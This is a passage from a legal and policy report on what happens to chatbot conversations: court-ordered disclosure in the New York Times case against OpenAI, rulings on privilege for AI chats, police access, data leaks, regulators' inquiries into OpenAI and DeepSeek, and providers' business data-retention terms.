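The plaintiffs also wanted older chats that users had never deleted. In May 2025 they proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered up to 20 million, the plaintiffs asked the court for 120 million, and the two sides eventually agreed on 20 million.

According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), the 20 million chats were a random sample of consumer ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample left out business, education and API customers. *OpenAI's Discovery Dispute* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Anderson Kill, adds that it also left out temporary and deleted chats. The sample therefore did not include the chats that OpenAI had to save under the preservation order.

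In its objection to the court, OpenAI (2025) said that it compresses old conversations and moves them to offline storage, where only a few details, such as the date, remain searchable. To find every chat that mentions the New York Times, it would have to decompress and process billions of conversations. Its consumer pages explain how long it keeps a chat, but not whether its staff could search all users' chats for a phrase.

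In October 2025, after the two sides had agreed on a sample of 20 million conversations, the plaintiffs demanded all of it. OpenAI proposed to search the sample for the plaintiffs' articles, partly with n-gram matching, which looks for runs of words that two texts share, and to hand over only the matches. The plaintiffs and their expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations contained relevant output, which would be 200 to 1,200 conversations in the sample.

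In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and she confirmed her decision in December. She reasoned that even chats with no copied text could matter because OpenAI's defence is fair use, a rule that permits some copying without a licence. If OpenAI argues that people mostly use ChatGPT for other things, the plaintiffs can reasonably ask to see those chats.

She also relied on a copyright case brought by Concord Music Group, in which Anthropic produced five million of its users' prompts and replies. Anthropic had agreed to produce them without contesting the request, and OpenAI objected that the judge in that case had therefore never weighed the users' privacy.

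Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reported his finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported that he also rejected the proposal to search the sample first. OpenAI then complied with the orders.

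### What de-identification could protect

The people in the sample had nothing to do with the lawsuit and no chance to object. Wang relied on three safeguards, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026): the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, de-identification, and a protective order that restricts what the plaintiffs may do with the chats. Only the plaintiffs' outside lawyers and technical consultants could access the chats. OpenAI also set up controls to stop them copying or printing material that was not directly relevant, according to its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*.

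OpenAI's software removed names, contact details, identifying numbers and passwords. But OpenAI (2025) warned in a letter to Wang that the software was not designed to remove "information that is private but not directly identifying", such as medical details, finances or secret source code. These details can identify a person even without a name, as they can in chats used for training.

If the process left enough to identify someone in one conversation in a thousand, 20,000 people's chats would be recognisable. That rate is a guess, and the court papers do not contain a measured rate. A lawyer bound by a court order is also much less likely than the writer's neighbours to try to work out who wrote a chat.

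OpenAI had an interest in stressing these limits because it was trying to avoid handing over evidence. But its warning also applies to its retention rule, which lets it keep de-identified chats after users delete them.

The Times had made a similar argument to protect its own staff when OpenAI asked for 82,150 chats from an internal tool that the newspaper had built on OpenAI's models. The Times cited reporters' confidentiality, and Wang did not make it hand over the chats. OpenAI complained that she had given the Times, a party to the lawsuit, more protection than people who were not involved in it.

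### Another 88 million, and where the case stands

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs. The order required the two sides to agree on how to de-identify the logs, according to the text quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that follows AI copyright cases. With the original sample, these collections make up the 108 million conversations that Christakis counts.

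Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that the 88 million logs dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles. The logs are valuable to the plaintiffs because copied passages would be more common in older replies. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, described the logs as "recently discovered".

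The plaintiffs dispute that description. According to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), they allege that OpenAI had gathered the 78 million chats before the Times sued and used them internally to measure how far ChatGPT's replies infringed copyright. If so, OpenAI already had a large, searchable store of de-identified conversations. This store may be an example of the de-identified data that OpenAI exempts from deletion, and the case produced a figure for its size that no public policy had given.

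In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that it deleted or compressed billions of conversations, continued to delete some after the May 2025 order, and replaced millions of the logs they had chosen for the sample. They also say it redacted the sample so heavily that it became "unusable". OpenAI had argued that its de-identification removed too little. Both sides could be right, because a program that deletes every number and proper name will damage a chat about a news article while leaving a medical history readable.

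In the motion, the plaintiffs also dispute OpenAI's claim that it could not easily search its logs. They say an OpenAI engineer, Vincent Monaco, contradicted the claim under oath in April 2026, but the public copy omits much of the testimony. The Associated Press reporters O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, got no immediate response from the company. The motion is one side's accusation, and OpenAI was still relying on the disputed sample three months later.

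In a brief of 23 October, OpenAI argued that its expert had found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The plaintiffs' earlier estimate was at least eight times as high, but it covered relevant outputs in general, not only exact copies. At a rate as low as OpenAI's, 100,000 random chats would probably have contained no exact copies, which explains why the plaintiffs wanted such large samples.

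Both sides have asked the judge to decide central questions without a trial. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported on 2 November that the publishers, who claim rights to 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling.

### Heppner and Warner

In the New York Times case, OpenAI handed over strangers' conversations. Two rulings of 10 February 2026 concerned whether people could protect their own conversations. Two protections in American law might apply. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communication between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and the work product doctrine covers material prepared for a lawsuit.

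Bradley Heppner, a businessman under investigation for fraud, used Anthropic's Claude to organise his thoughts about his defence. His lawyers had not told him to do this, but some of his prompts contained things he had learned from them. When the FBI arrested him in November 2025, it seized devices that held the results, and his lawyers claimed protection for 31 documents.

In United States v. Heppner, Judge Jed Rakoff decided that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered documents Heppner had made with Claude. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *AI Privilege Waivers* (2026), the judge found that the documents were not privileged because Claude is not a lawyer, Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality, and he had not used Claude to get legal advice. They were not work product because Heppner had made them on his own initiative and they did not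 reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time. Sending them to his lawyers afterwards did not change their status.

On confidentiality, Rakoff relied on Anthropic's privacy policy, under which the company collects prompts and replies, uses them for training, and may disclose them to third parties, including the government. He therefore treated the rights the company had reserved as enough to defeat confidentiality, whether or not it had exercised any of them on Heppner's chats. If Heppner used Claude before Anthropic changed its default in the autumn of 2025, the company had probably not trained on his chats.

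The ruling does not establish that clients lose privilege whenever they use AI. Rakoff acknowledged that the result might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use the tool. He also did not have to decide whether privilege would survive on a business service whose contract forbids training and disclosure. The FBI found the documents on Heppner's own devices, so the case did not depend on what Anthropic stored, and deleting the chats from Claude's history would not have removed those copies.

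In Warner v. Gilbarco, a civil employment case in Michigan, the plaintiff represented herself and used ChatGPT to help prepare her case. The defendants asked for her prompts and the replies. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused, holding that they were protected as work product. He found that typing her material into ChatGPT did not give up the protection, because losing it normally requires disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way that makes it likely to reach an opponent. He treated the chatbot as a tool, not as a person who had received the material.

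Christakis calls the two rulings conflicting, and they differ on whether a person's own preparation with a chatbot counts as work product. This is partly because Warner was acting as her own lawyer, whereas Heppner had lawyers but worked without them. Rakoff's point about the privacy policy concerned privilege, which is easier to lose than work-product protection because disclosure to almost any outsider can end it. Neither decision binds other courts.

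The Warner ruling protects only a litigant's preparation for a lawsuit. Christakis points out that an opponent in a divorce or an employment or business dispute can demand a person's chats. A message to ChatGPT last year about hiding savings from a spouse, for example, would not be protected, because it was not preparation for a trial and there is no general "AI privilege."

### When the provider goes to the police

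A company may also report a user to the police without waiting for a demand. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of a Canadian teenager. According to Mother Jones (2026), some staff discussed whether to alert the police, but the company's leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm and banned the account instead. Eight months later the user killed eight people in the British Columbia town of Tumbler Ridge, including five children and an educator at a school.

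OpenAI later confirmed these events, so it must have kept some record of the account for those eight months. This fits the security exception in its retention rules.

American law permits but does not require a provider to disclose messages without a warrant if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Lawmakers wrote the rule for email and messaging. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* objects that an American company made the decision alone and that no Canadian regulator had the power to scrutinise it.

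In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Diab opposes a legal duty to report, arguing that providers lack the context to tell which threats are real. He adds that the police already knew the Tumbler Ridge attacker well, so it is unclear whether another report would have prevented the attack.

If OpenAI's software and reviewers wrongly judged one in a million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users to be dangerous, the police would receive 1,200 mistaken reports a week. Such a report could send armed officers to someone's home, and Christakis's examples include an armed police call-out in Strasbourg. A reporting threshold strict enough to prevent these mistakes will also miss some real attackers.

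Outsiders cannot judge how well the companies strike this balance because, as Christakis notes, almost nothing is public about their criteria, the number of reports or the error rate. Users are also unlikely to learn the threshold for reporting from a privacy policy that mentions only disclosure "to prevent harm".

### Warrants, preservation requests and searches by prompt

American law has not settled what police must show to obtain chat records. The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for a search, but under the third-party doctrine people can lose that protection for information they give a company, such as bank records. The Supreme Court limited the doctrine in Carpenter v. United States (2018), which concerned a week or more of a phone's location history.

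Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, a law firm's report on a 2026 conference panel, describes the argument for extending that decision to chatbots. Chats can be even more revealing than location records, and they accumulate for as long as the provider keeps them. The panellists therefore thought police generally need a warrant. They also thought the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, probably requires one for the contents of chats, but acknowledged that a court might disagree because the law's definitions are outdated.

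The panel warned that a court might find less expectation of privacy where several outside companies can see the data, for instance through plug-ins. Someone who connects ChatGPT to a travel app may therefore not only share data with the app but also weaken any privacy claim they make in court.

Police can stop a deletion before they have a warrant. Under the Stored Communications Act, a provider that receives a preservation request must keep the records it holds for 90 days, and the government can extend this by another 90. If someone deletes a chat on 1 March, OpenAI would normally erase it by 31 March. But if a request arrives on 20 March, the company must keep its copy until 18 June, or until 16 September with an extension, even though the chat no longer appears in the user's history. Christakis warns that such requests undermine both deletion and temporary chats without users noticing.

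Most demands for user data concern a known account, but with a reverse-prompt warrant the police know what someone typed and ask the provider who typed it. Forbes reported an early case in October 2025. A suspect in a child-abuse investigation had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some of the prompts, and the Department of Homeland Security asked OpenAI to identify the user who had entered them.

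The danger of such a warrant depends on its wording. A warrant quoting an odd sentence that only one person is likely to have written points to one account, but a warrant for everyone who asked which painkillers are fatal in an overdose would cover nurses, novelists, worried parents and people thinking of suicide. The panellists saw the same problem in keyword warrants, which cover everyone who searched for a term, and in geofence warrants, which cover every phone in an area. They spoke while the Supreme Court was considering Chatrie, a case about a geofence that included homes, businesses and a church.

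OpenAI has a strong practical reason to resist a broad reverse-prompt warrant if it has to decompress billions of conversations to look for one phrase. But if it can search its logs easily, as the Times and its co-plaintiffs allege in their dispute with the company, users would depend mainly on judges refusing such warrants.

The companies' published figures suggest that ordinary police demands were still rare a few years ago. Forbes, citing OpenAI's own report, wrote that OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and then disclosed information from 132 accounts. These disclosures affected far fewer people than the copyright case, but they were about identified users, whereas the court required OpenAI to remove names from the 20 million chats. The figures leave out reports that a company makes on its own initiative, and they predate much of ChatGPT's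 growth.

### Accidental exposure

Some conversations became public because users shared them. ChatGPT lets users create a link to a chat, and in 2025 it offered a checkbox that let search engines list the shared page. People who ticked it may have thought they were sending the page to a friend, but strangers found personal conversations through Google. OpenAI withdrew the option that summer. In August 2025 Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. Grok's share button had published them as web pages without warning users that search engines could list them.

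Sharing a chat creates a separate public copy, so users can learn little from the private chat's retention period about how long that copy will last. Withdrawing the link may not remove copies that a search engine or another website has already made.

In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million lines of log entries, including some users' chat history in readable form and secret keys for the company's systems. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it. Wiz did not establish how many outsiders, if any, had read the data. The chat text was in operational logs, which engineers use to run a service and which users cannot see or clear from their chat history.

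In October 2026, researchers at the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. They reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet. Anthropic confirmed that the intrusion had exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said it had exposed no conversations. The company's statement is the main evidence that conversations were not exposed. If it is accurate, Anthropic stored chats apart from the systems the researchers entered, which protects the chats even when an attacker gets into those systems.

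## What regulators found when they could demand answers

Under the GDPR, data-protection authorities can order a company to answer questions and hand over information. They can also inspect its premises and equipment, and fine it if it refuses.

A Canadian inquiry into OpenAI shows how much more a regulator can collect than an outside researcher. The federal privacy commissioner opened it in April 2023 after a complaint, and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined a month later. According to their May 2026 report, *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada), OpenAI's lawyers supplied long written submissions and the results of the company's internal tests of its privacy measures. The investigators interviewed several employees, some at the company's San Francisco headquarters. They also tested ChatGPT in the commissioner's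 laboratory, where they created accounts and tried the tool that exports a user's data. They used press reports and academic studies only for context.

### Canada: OpenAI did train on chats

King and colleagues had to assume that OpenAI used its right to train on consumer chats. The Canadian regulators established that OpenAI had trained at least GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the inquiry began, on those chats.

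OpenAI trained these models in two stages. In pre-training, the models learned from a vast collection of web pages and licensed material to predict the next piece of a text. In fine-tuning, OpenAI adjusted their behaviour using examples and feedback from human trainers, as well as a subset of users' ChatGPT conversations. The regulators based this description on OpenAI's own submissions and interviews, but the company had little reason to admit to a practice it did not follow.

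According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT*, regulators concluded that OpenAI's original training of ChatGPT broke federal and provincial privacy law. They found that OpenAI collected far more personal information than it needed, without valid consent. This information could include health conditions, political views and details about children. Many users did not know that OpenAI collected their data and used it for training. OpenAI did not make clear that the publicly accessible sources it used could include social media and discussion forums. It also released ChatGPT without rules for deleting data, but has since adopted formal retention schedules.

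OpenAI replied that its practices and notices already complied with the laws in most respects. It argued that Canadian law could not cover anything it did before it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, since it had no office or staff in the country. The regulators rejected this because OpenAI had built ChatGPT partly from Canadians' personal information and was still using those datasets. OpenAI also argued that the laws exempt replies people generate for personal use. The regulators answered that the exemption protects individuals, not companies engaged in commerce.

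The four regulators applied different laws to the same facts and reached different outcomes. The federal commissioner considered the complaint "conditionally resolved", so the outcome depends on OpenAI keeping its promises. British Columbia and Alberta left it unresolved because OpenAI built its models on scraped data, which breached their consent rules. Quebec also left the consent issue unresolved. The federal commissioner can only make recommendations, while the provincial regulators can issue orders.

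OpenAI has retired those models and now uses a filter to mask names, phone numbers and similar details in training data. The regulators mention this filter in their summary for web pages and licensed datasets but not for chats. OpenAI promised that by early August 2026, people using the ChatGPT website without signing in would see a notice before their first prompt. The notice would tell them that OpenAI may review their chats and train on them, and advise them not to share sensitive information. OpenAI also agreed to make its data exports easier to understand and to confirm stronger protection for retired datasets, both by early November. It must report to the regulators every quarter until it has met all its commitments.

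### Italy: a fine that did not survive

Italy acted against OpenAI faster than Canada did but lost in court. On 20 March 2023 a data breach let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's active conversations, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Ten days later Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. On 11 April it suspended the ban and ordered changes, including an information campaign in the main Italian media.

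The case then went through two rounds of written questions, formal charges in January 2024 and a hearing. In its decision of 2 November 2024, the Garante found five infringements, as the Tribunale di Roma (2026) lists them in its judgment:

- OpenAI did not notify the Garante of the breach.
- It did not prove that it had identified a legal basis for training ChatGPT's models before it started.
- Its privacy policy did not give people proper information.
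- It had no system for checking users' ages.
- It did not run the information campaign that the Garante had ordered.

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. On legal basis, it found against OpenAI because the company had not documented its choice in time, and the GDPR requires companies to be able to show that they comply. The Garante's public statement went further. Nairametrics' *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT* (2024) quotes it as saying that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis". OpenAI's public policy gives some support to the Garante's complaint about transparency, since the company added its explanations of the legal basis and of training only after the ban.

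OpenAI defended its record on privacy and argued that the decision to fine it undermined Italy's ambitions in AI, according to Gülen (2024), *Italy slaps OpenAI with a €15M fine over GDPR breach in ChatGPT*. It appealed on ten grounds. The court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026.

The first ground was enough. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that handles data across the EU deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it has its main European office. OpenAI set up its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the breach, and the Irish regulator formally recognised it on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante sent its charges.

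The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements OpenAI had completed before the Irish recognition, and it had sent Ireland its files on the continuing ones. Judge Damiana Colla rejected the distinction. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless the first regulator has already adopted a final decision. She also reasoned that the distinction would require a court to decide what kind of infringement had occurred before it could decide who had the power to judge it.

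The Garante would apparently have kept the case if it had finished before mid-February 2024. The ruling therefore means that a company under investigation in one EU country can change its regulator by opening an office in another before the decision. But the rule stops two authorities from both claiming the same case, which was one of the court's reasons for following it.

Colla decided only the question of jurisdiction and did not consider the other nine grounds, as the law firm ADVANT Nctm explains in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) is therefore wrong to describe the ruling as overturning the substance of the Garante's decision. No court has decided whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training or should have checked ages. The Garante's findings no longer have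 legal force, and they are harder to access because the Garante removed the decision from its website after the court suspended it.

### South Korea: where DeepSeek's prompts went

DeepSeek launched its chatbot in South Korea on 15 January 2025. Within weeks the country's regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), was working with specialist institutions to set up the service and analyse its traffic, according to Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Raises Security Concerns Over DeepSeek*. The Korea Times (2025) reported that the PIPC had found user information going to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but needed to investigate further to learn why. Academic researchers who analyse traffic face the same limit. DeepSeek then gave the PIPC documents about its transfers.

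On 24 April, the PIPC announced that DeepSeek had sent user data to three companies in China and one in the United States without telling users or asking for their consent, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). One of the Chinese companies, the ByteDance affiliate Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, received the text of users' prompts and information about their devices, networks and apps.

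DeepSeek answered that Volcano Engine was legally separate from ByteDance and that it used Volcano Engine's cloud services to improve security and the user interface. It promised that the data would not be used for marketing. The PIPC replied that these purposes did not require sending whole prompts. Any provider's explanation of a transfer can be tested the same way, because a company can have a good reason to use a vendor and still send it more data than the job needs.

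*DeepSeek One Year Later*, a legal study by Christakis and Raj (2026), draws on the PIPC's documents and allows a comparison of DeepSeek's public terms with what the inquiry established:

| Subject | DeepSeek's public documents at launch | What the PIPC established | What DeepSeek changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers abroad | Did not disclose the transfers to the four companies | Prompts went to Volcano Engine | Blocked new transfers of prompts |
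| Training | Mentioned only "service provision and improvement" | DeepSeek used prompts for AI development, with no way to refuse | Added an opt-out on 17 March |
| Typing patterns | Claimed the right to collect "keystroke patterns and rhythms" | According to DeepSeek, it had never collected them | Removed the clause |
| Children under 14 | Did not permit them to use the service | DeepSeek did not check ages at sign-up | Added an age check |
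| Required details | Gave no deletion procedure or privacy officer, and had no Korean version | The omissions broke Korean law | Wrote a Korean policy with these details |

DeepSeek's privacy policy at launch mentioned recording keystrokes, which the company says it never did, but did not disclose that another company was receiving users' prompts. It did say that DeepSeek stored data in China.

Christakis's comparison of chatbots did not establish whether DeepSeek trained on chats, but the PIPC found that it had. Christakis and Raj add that DeepSeek's December 2025 policy still did not clearly offer Europeans a way to opt out of training.

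The PIPC's estimate that the transfers may have affected 1.5 million users appears to multiply about 50,000 daily users by 30 days, which counts a daily user 30 times. The number of different people could be much closer to 50,000. Most reports give 10 April, twelve weeks after launch, as the date DeepSeek stopped sending prompts. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data* gives 10 March, probably by mistake.

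The PIPC recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano Engine and establish a legal basis for sending data abroad. Such a recommendation becomes equivalent to a binding order if the company accepts it within ten days. Christakis and Raj report that DeepSeek accepted. It reopened downloads on 28 April, and the PIPC planned at least two follow-up checks.

Italy's Garante got much less from DeepSeek. It sent the company questions on 28 January 2025, and DeepSeek replied the next day that the GDPR did not apply to it and that it had withdrawn its app from Italian app stores. The Garante found that the website still worked in Italy and on 30 January imposed a ban, which was still in force a year later. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference partly to the PIPC's record of tough enforcement. A legal duty to answer gives a regulator little if the company has no office in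 the country and can do without users there.

### Sending data across borders

Under the GDPR, a company may send personal data outside the European Economic Area if the European Commission has decided that the destination protects it adequately. Otherwise the company needs safeguards, usually a standard contract that the Commission has approved, and the people whose data it sends must have protection essentially equivalent to that in the EU. A contract alone may not achieve this, because it does not bind the recipient's government.

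The Commission has made no such decision for China. In June 2025 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) declared DeepSeek's transfer of users' data to China unlawful and notified Apple and Google that the app was illegal content, but neither company removed it.

Christakis and Raj think this may be the wrong legal argument. Guidance from the European Data Protection Board defines a transfer as a company subject to the GDPR passing data to another company outside the European Economic Area. Someone in Berlin who types a question into a Chinese website sends the data herself, so the transfer rules do not apply. DeepSeek would still have to give her the GDPR's other protections, including security, and the Garante relied on the security rule when it objected to storage in China.

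The definition would apply, though, if DeepSeek then passed a European's prompt to Volcano Engine, because one company would be giving it to another in China. The Berlin regulator also referred to Chinese data processors, so part of its argument may hold up. But the Korean findings concern Korean users and don't show that Europeans' prompts took the same route.

People often treat the place of storage, the provider's home country and the reach of its government as one question, but the answers can differ:

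| Service | Place of storage | Company that handles the prompts | Governments that could demand them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app | China | DeepSeek, a Chinese company | China |
| DeepSeek's model on a German hospital's own servers | Germany | The hospital | Germany |
| OpenAI's API with European storage | Europe | OpenAI, an American company | The United States and the European country concerned |

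The second row is possible because DeepSeek published its models for anyone to download. The IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question* explains that an organisation running one on its own machines sends no data to China. A rule against "Chinese AI" would therefore ban an arrangement that avoids storing data in China, although the rule might have other justifications.

Storing data in Europe does not put it out of reach of American law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that a provider controls wherever it is stored, though they need the appropriate legal order and the provider can challenge it.

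Sending user data to vendors can also put it within reach of more governments. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, but one of the four recipients of its South Korean users' data was in the United States.

### What the inquiries left out

The Canadian regulators excluded apps built on OpenAI's API, custom GPTs and image generation. They considered new safeguards that OpenAI described for its later models but did not test those models. Their laboratory tests ended in May 2024, before ChatGPT had advertising, so the tests could not cover how the advertising system uses chats.

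The PIPC's announced findings do not cover what Volcano Engine did with the prompts it received, or whether the Chinese government obtained any of them. China's Foreign Ministry responded that the government has never asked companies to collect or store data illegally, and never will, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules*. That denial does not cover demands that are lawful in China. In April 2025 a US House of Representatives committee alleged that DeepSeek was passing Americans' data to the Chinese Communist Party through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company. Such a connection would give the government a possible route to the data, but would not prove that anyone used it.

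## Terms for business, education and API customers

The Canadian inquiry left out apps that other companies build on OpenAI's API, and studies of providers' policies have mostly left out business customers. King and colleagues examined only consumer chatbots because all six companies they studied have one, but not all run an API or a cloud platform. An organisation that wants to know what happens to its prompts therefore has to rely largely on its contract.

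### What the contract documents commit a provider to

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the main agreement for these customers, the company may not train models on customers' prompts and replies and must treat them as confidential. If a law or court requires it to disclose them, it must notify the customer unless the order forbids that. Anthropic can change the terms with 30 days' notice, but not retroactively, so a new version should not let it train on prompts it has already received.

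Anthropic and OpenAI both include a data processing agreement, sometimes called an addendum, in their commercial terms. The provider promises to act as a processor, to use personal data only to deliver the service on the customer's instructions, and not to sell it. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), the customer also guarantees that it has given people every notice and obtained every consent the law requires. A school that uploaded pupils' essays without a legally required notice to parents would break its contract as well as the law.

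The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, such as health and religion. The schedule at the end of Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* lists the special categories it covers as "None", and OpenAI's schedule anticipates sensitive data only where a user includes it unexpectedly. A European hospital that plans to send patient notes would need different wording. In the United States, HIPAA requires a separate contract called a business associate agreement, which both companies offer.

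OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* (2026) names 19 outside companies that may handle customers' data and gives the location and purpose of each, which is far more precise than a consumer policy's reference to "service providers". Seven provide cloud infrastructure or deliver web traffic, and others run customer support or review flagged content.

Security attestations are reports by outside auditors. The most common, SOC 2, covers controls such as who can open a database and how quickly a departing employee loses access. Anthropic has such audits every year and gives the reports to customers who request them in writing, and those customers must keep them confidential.

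### How the providers compare

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training on business data | Only if the customer opts in | Not without the customer's express permission |
| API logs by default | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Storage location | Ten regions, for approved customers | United States |
| New subprocessors | 30 days to object | 15 days to object |
| Notice of a security breach | "Without undue delay" | Within 48 hours of discovery |
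| Audits by the customer | Once a year | Once a year |

Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell models through their own cloud services under their own terms. Microsoft's terms include abuse monitoring in Azure, and Google promised in 2024 not to use paying Gemini API customers' prompts to improve its products. Amazon is the data processor for Claude on its Bedrock service, so Amazon's terms cover retention and subprocessors for customers there.

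The 30-day rule covers API requests but not saved chats. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company keeps conversations in its business chat products until someone deletes them, then erases them from its back-end storage within 30 days. It keeps chats sent as feedback for five years. Enterprise customers can set a shorter retention period for their chats, with a minimum of 30 days.

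Anthropic's Compliance API lets an organisation retrieve records of how its staff use Claude. Transcripts from apps such as Claude Code stay available there for six years by default. An administrator who has read only the API terms could easily miss this.

People can read business data at both companies. ConductAtlas quotes OpenAI as limiting access to API data to specialised contractors and to staff who work on engineering support, suspected abuse or legal compliance. According to the subprocessor list, OpenAI may also send samples of flagged content to outside moderators at TaskUs in the Philippines and at Accenture in the Philippines, the United States and Canada.

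OpenAI's business plans differ in how they handle data, so "business plan" is too broad a category for comparing terms. The moderators review flagged content from the API and ChatGPT Business, but on Enterprise and Edu they moderate only custom GPTs. OpenAI says Enterprise, Healthcare and Edu customers can control retention periods, but doesn't list Business among them. The 2025 preservation order also covered ChatGPT Business, then called Team, but exempted Enterprise and Edu.

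Keeping an organisation's data in one country depends on where the provider processes it as well as where it stores it. OpenAI offers storage in ten regions but runs the models locally in only three: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. A British hospital that chooses the UK gets storage there, but the computing may take place elsewhere. Account details, usage statistics and other "system data" can still leave the chosen region. For models released since March 2026, OpenAI charges 10% more for this regional service. Anthropic stores business data in the United States but may process it in Europe, Asia or Australia unless the customer arranges otherwise, according to its page *Where are your servers located?*

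Customers accept the existing subprocessors when they sign and can object to new ones. Anthropic allows 15 days to object, then treats the customer as having agreed, so a university that closes over Christmas could miss the whole period. OpenAI allows 30 days, but it may announce a change in a blog post, and only customers who subscribe get an email. Objecting gives a customer little power. OpenAI promises to look for an alternative, and if that fails, either side can end the contract, with a refund of unused prepaid fees. Anthropic promises to seek a solution in good faith.

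### What zero data retention covers

Zero data retention is mainly for API customers, who must request it. OpenAI must approve the customer, which then chooses whether it covers the whole organisation or certain projects. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, its sales team enables zero data retention for one organisation at a time, and a new organisation under the same account is not covered automatically.

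Anthropic does not offer zero data retention for the chat interfaces of Claude Team and Enterprise, so a law firm could have it for its programmers but not for its lawyers who use Claude in a browser.

OpenAI has a similar-sounding option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, that keeps prompts out of the abuse logs but still lets other features store them. The Responses API, which developers can use to send prompts, stores exchanges for at least 30 days by default. Zero data retention turns this storage off, but Modified Abuse Monitoring does not.

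Even with zero data retention, the provider still stores some things:

| What the customer uses | OpenAI's API | Anthropic's API |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary request and reply | Not stored | Not stored |
| Uploaded files | Until deleted | Until deleted or a set expiry date |
| Saved conversations and hosted agent sessions | Until deleted | Until deleted |
| Batches of requests | Until deleted | 29 days |
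| Web search | Live search is outside the agreement for health data | Not stored, but recent versions need a filtering feature turned off |
| Flagged content | Possible child sexual abuse images | Prompts and replies, up to two years |
| The newest models | Not stored, unless OpenAI withdraws the arrangement | 30 days, with exceptions |

A customer can use a feature that the arrangement doesn't cover without noticing, because Anthropic's API generally accepts the request and stores the data under that feature's normal rules. For example, Anthropic doesn't store a scanned letter that a clinic's programmer sends inside a request, but if the programmer uploads the same letter through the Files API, Anthropic keeps it until someone deletes it or it expires.

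Anthropic's separate arrangement for health data, HIPAA readiness, better protects customers from using an uncovered feature by mistake, because the API rejects most requests that do so. Unlike zero data retention, it allows Anthropic to store the data, with encryption, access controls and audit logs. Anthropic recommends it over zero data retention for patient data.

The exception for flagged content is the one most likely to surprise customers. If a safety filter flags a poison-control centre's question about nerve agents, for example, Anthropic may keep the question and reply for up to two years, regardless of its agreement with the centre. Anthropic also keeps its safety classifiers' results, even for customers with zero data retention.

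### Stricter rules for the newest models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic excluded its most capable models from ordinary zero data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and their 5.1 and 5.2 versions. The company requires at least 30 days' storage of prompts on every platform that offers these models. The API refuses requests to Fable 5 from an organisation with zero data retention until the organisation turns on storage for a particular workspace. Older models keep their existing terms.

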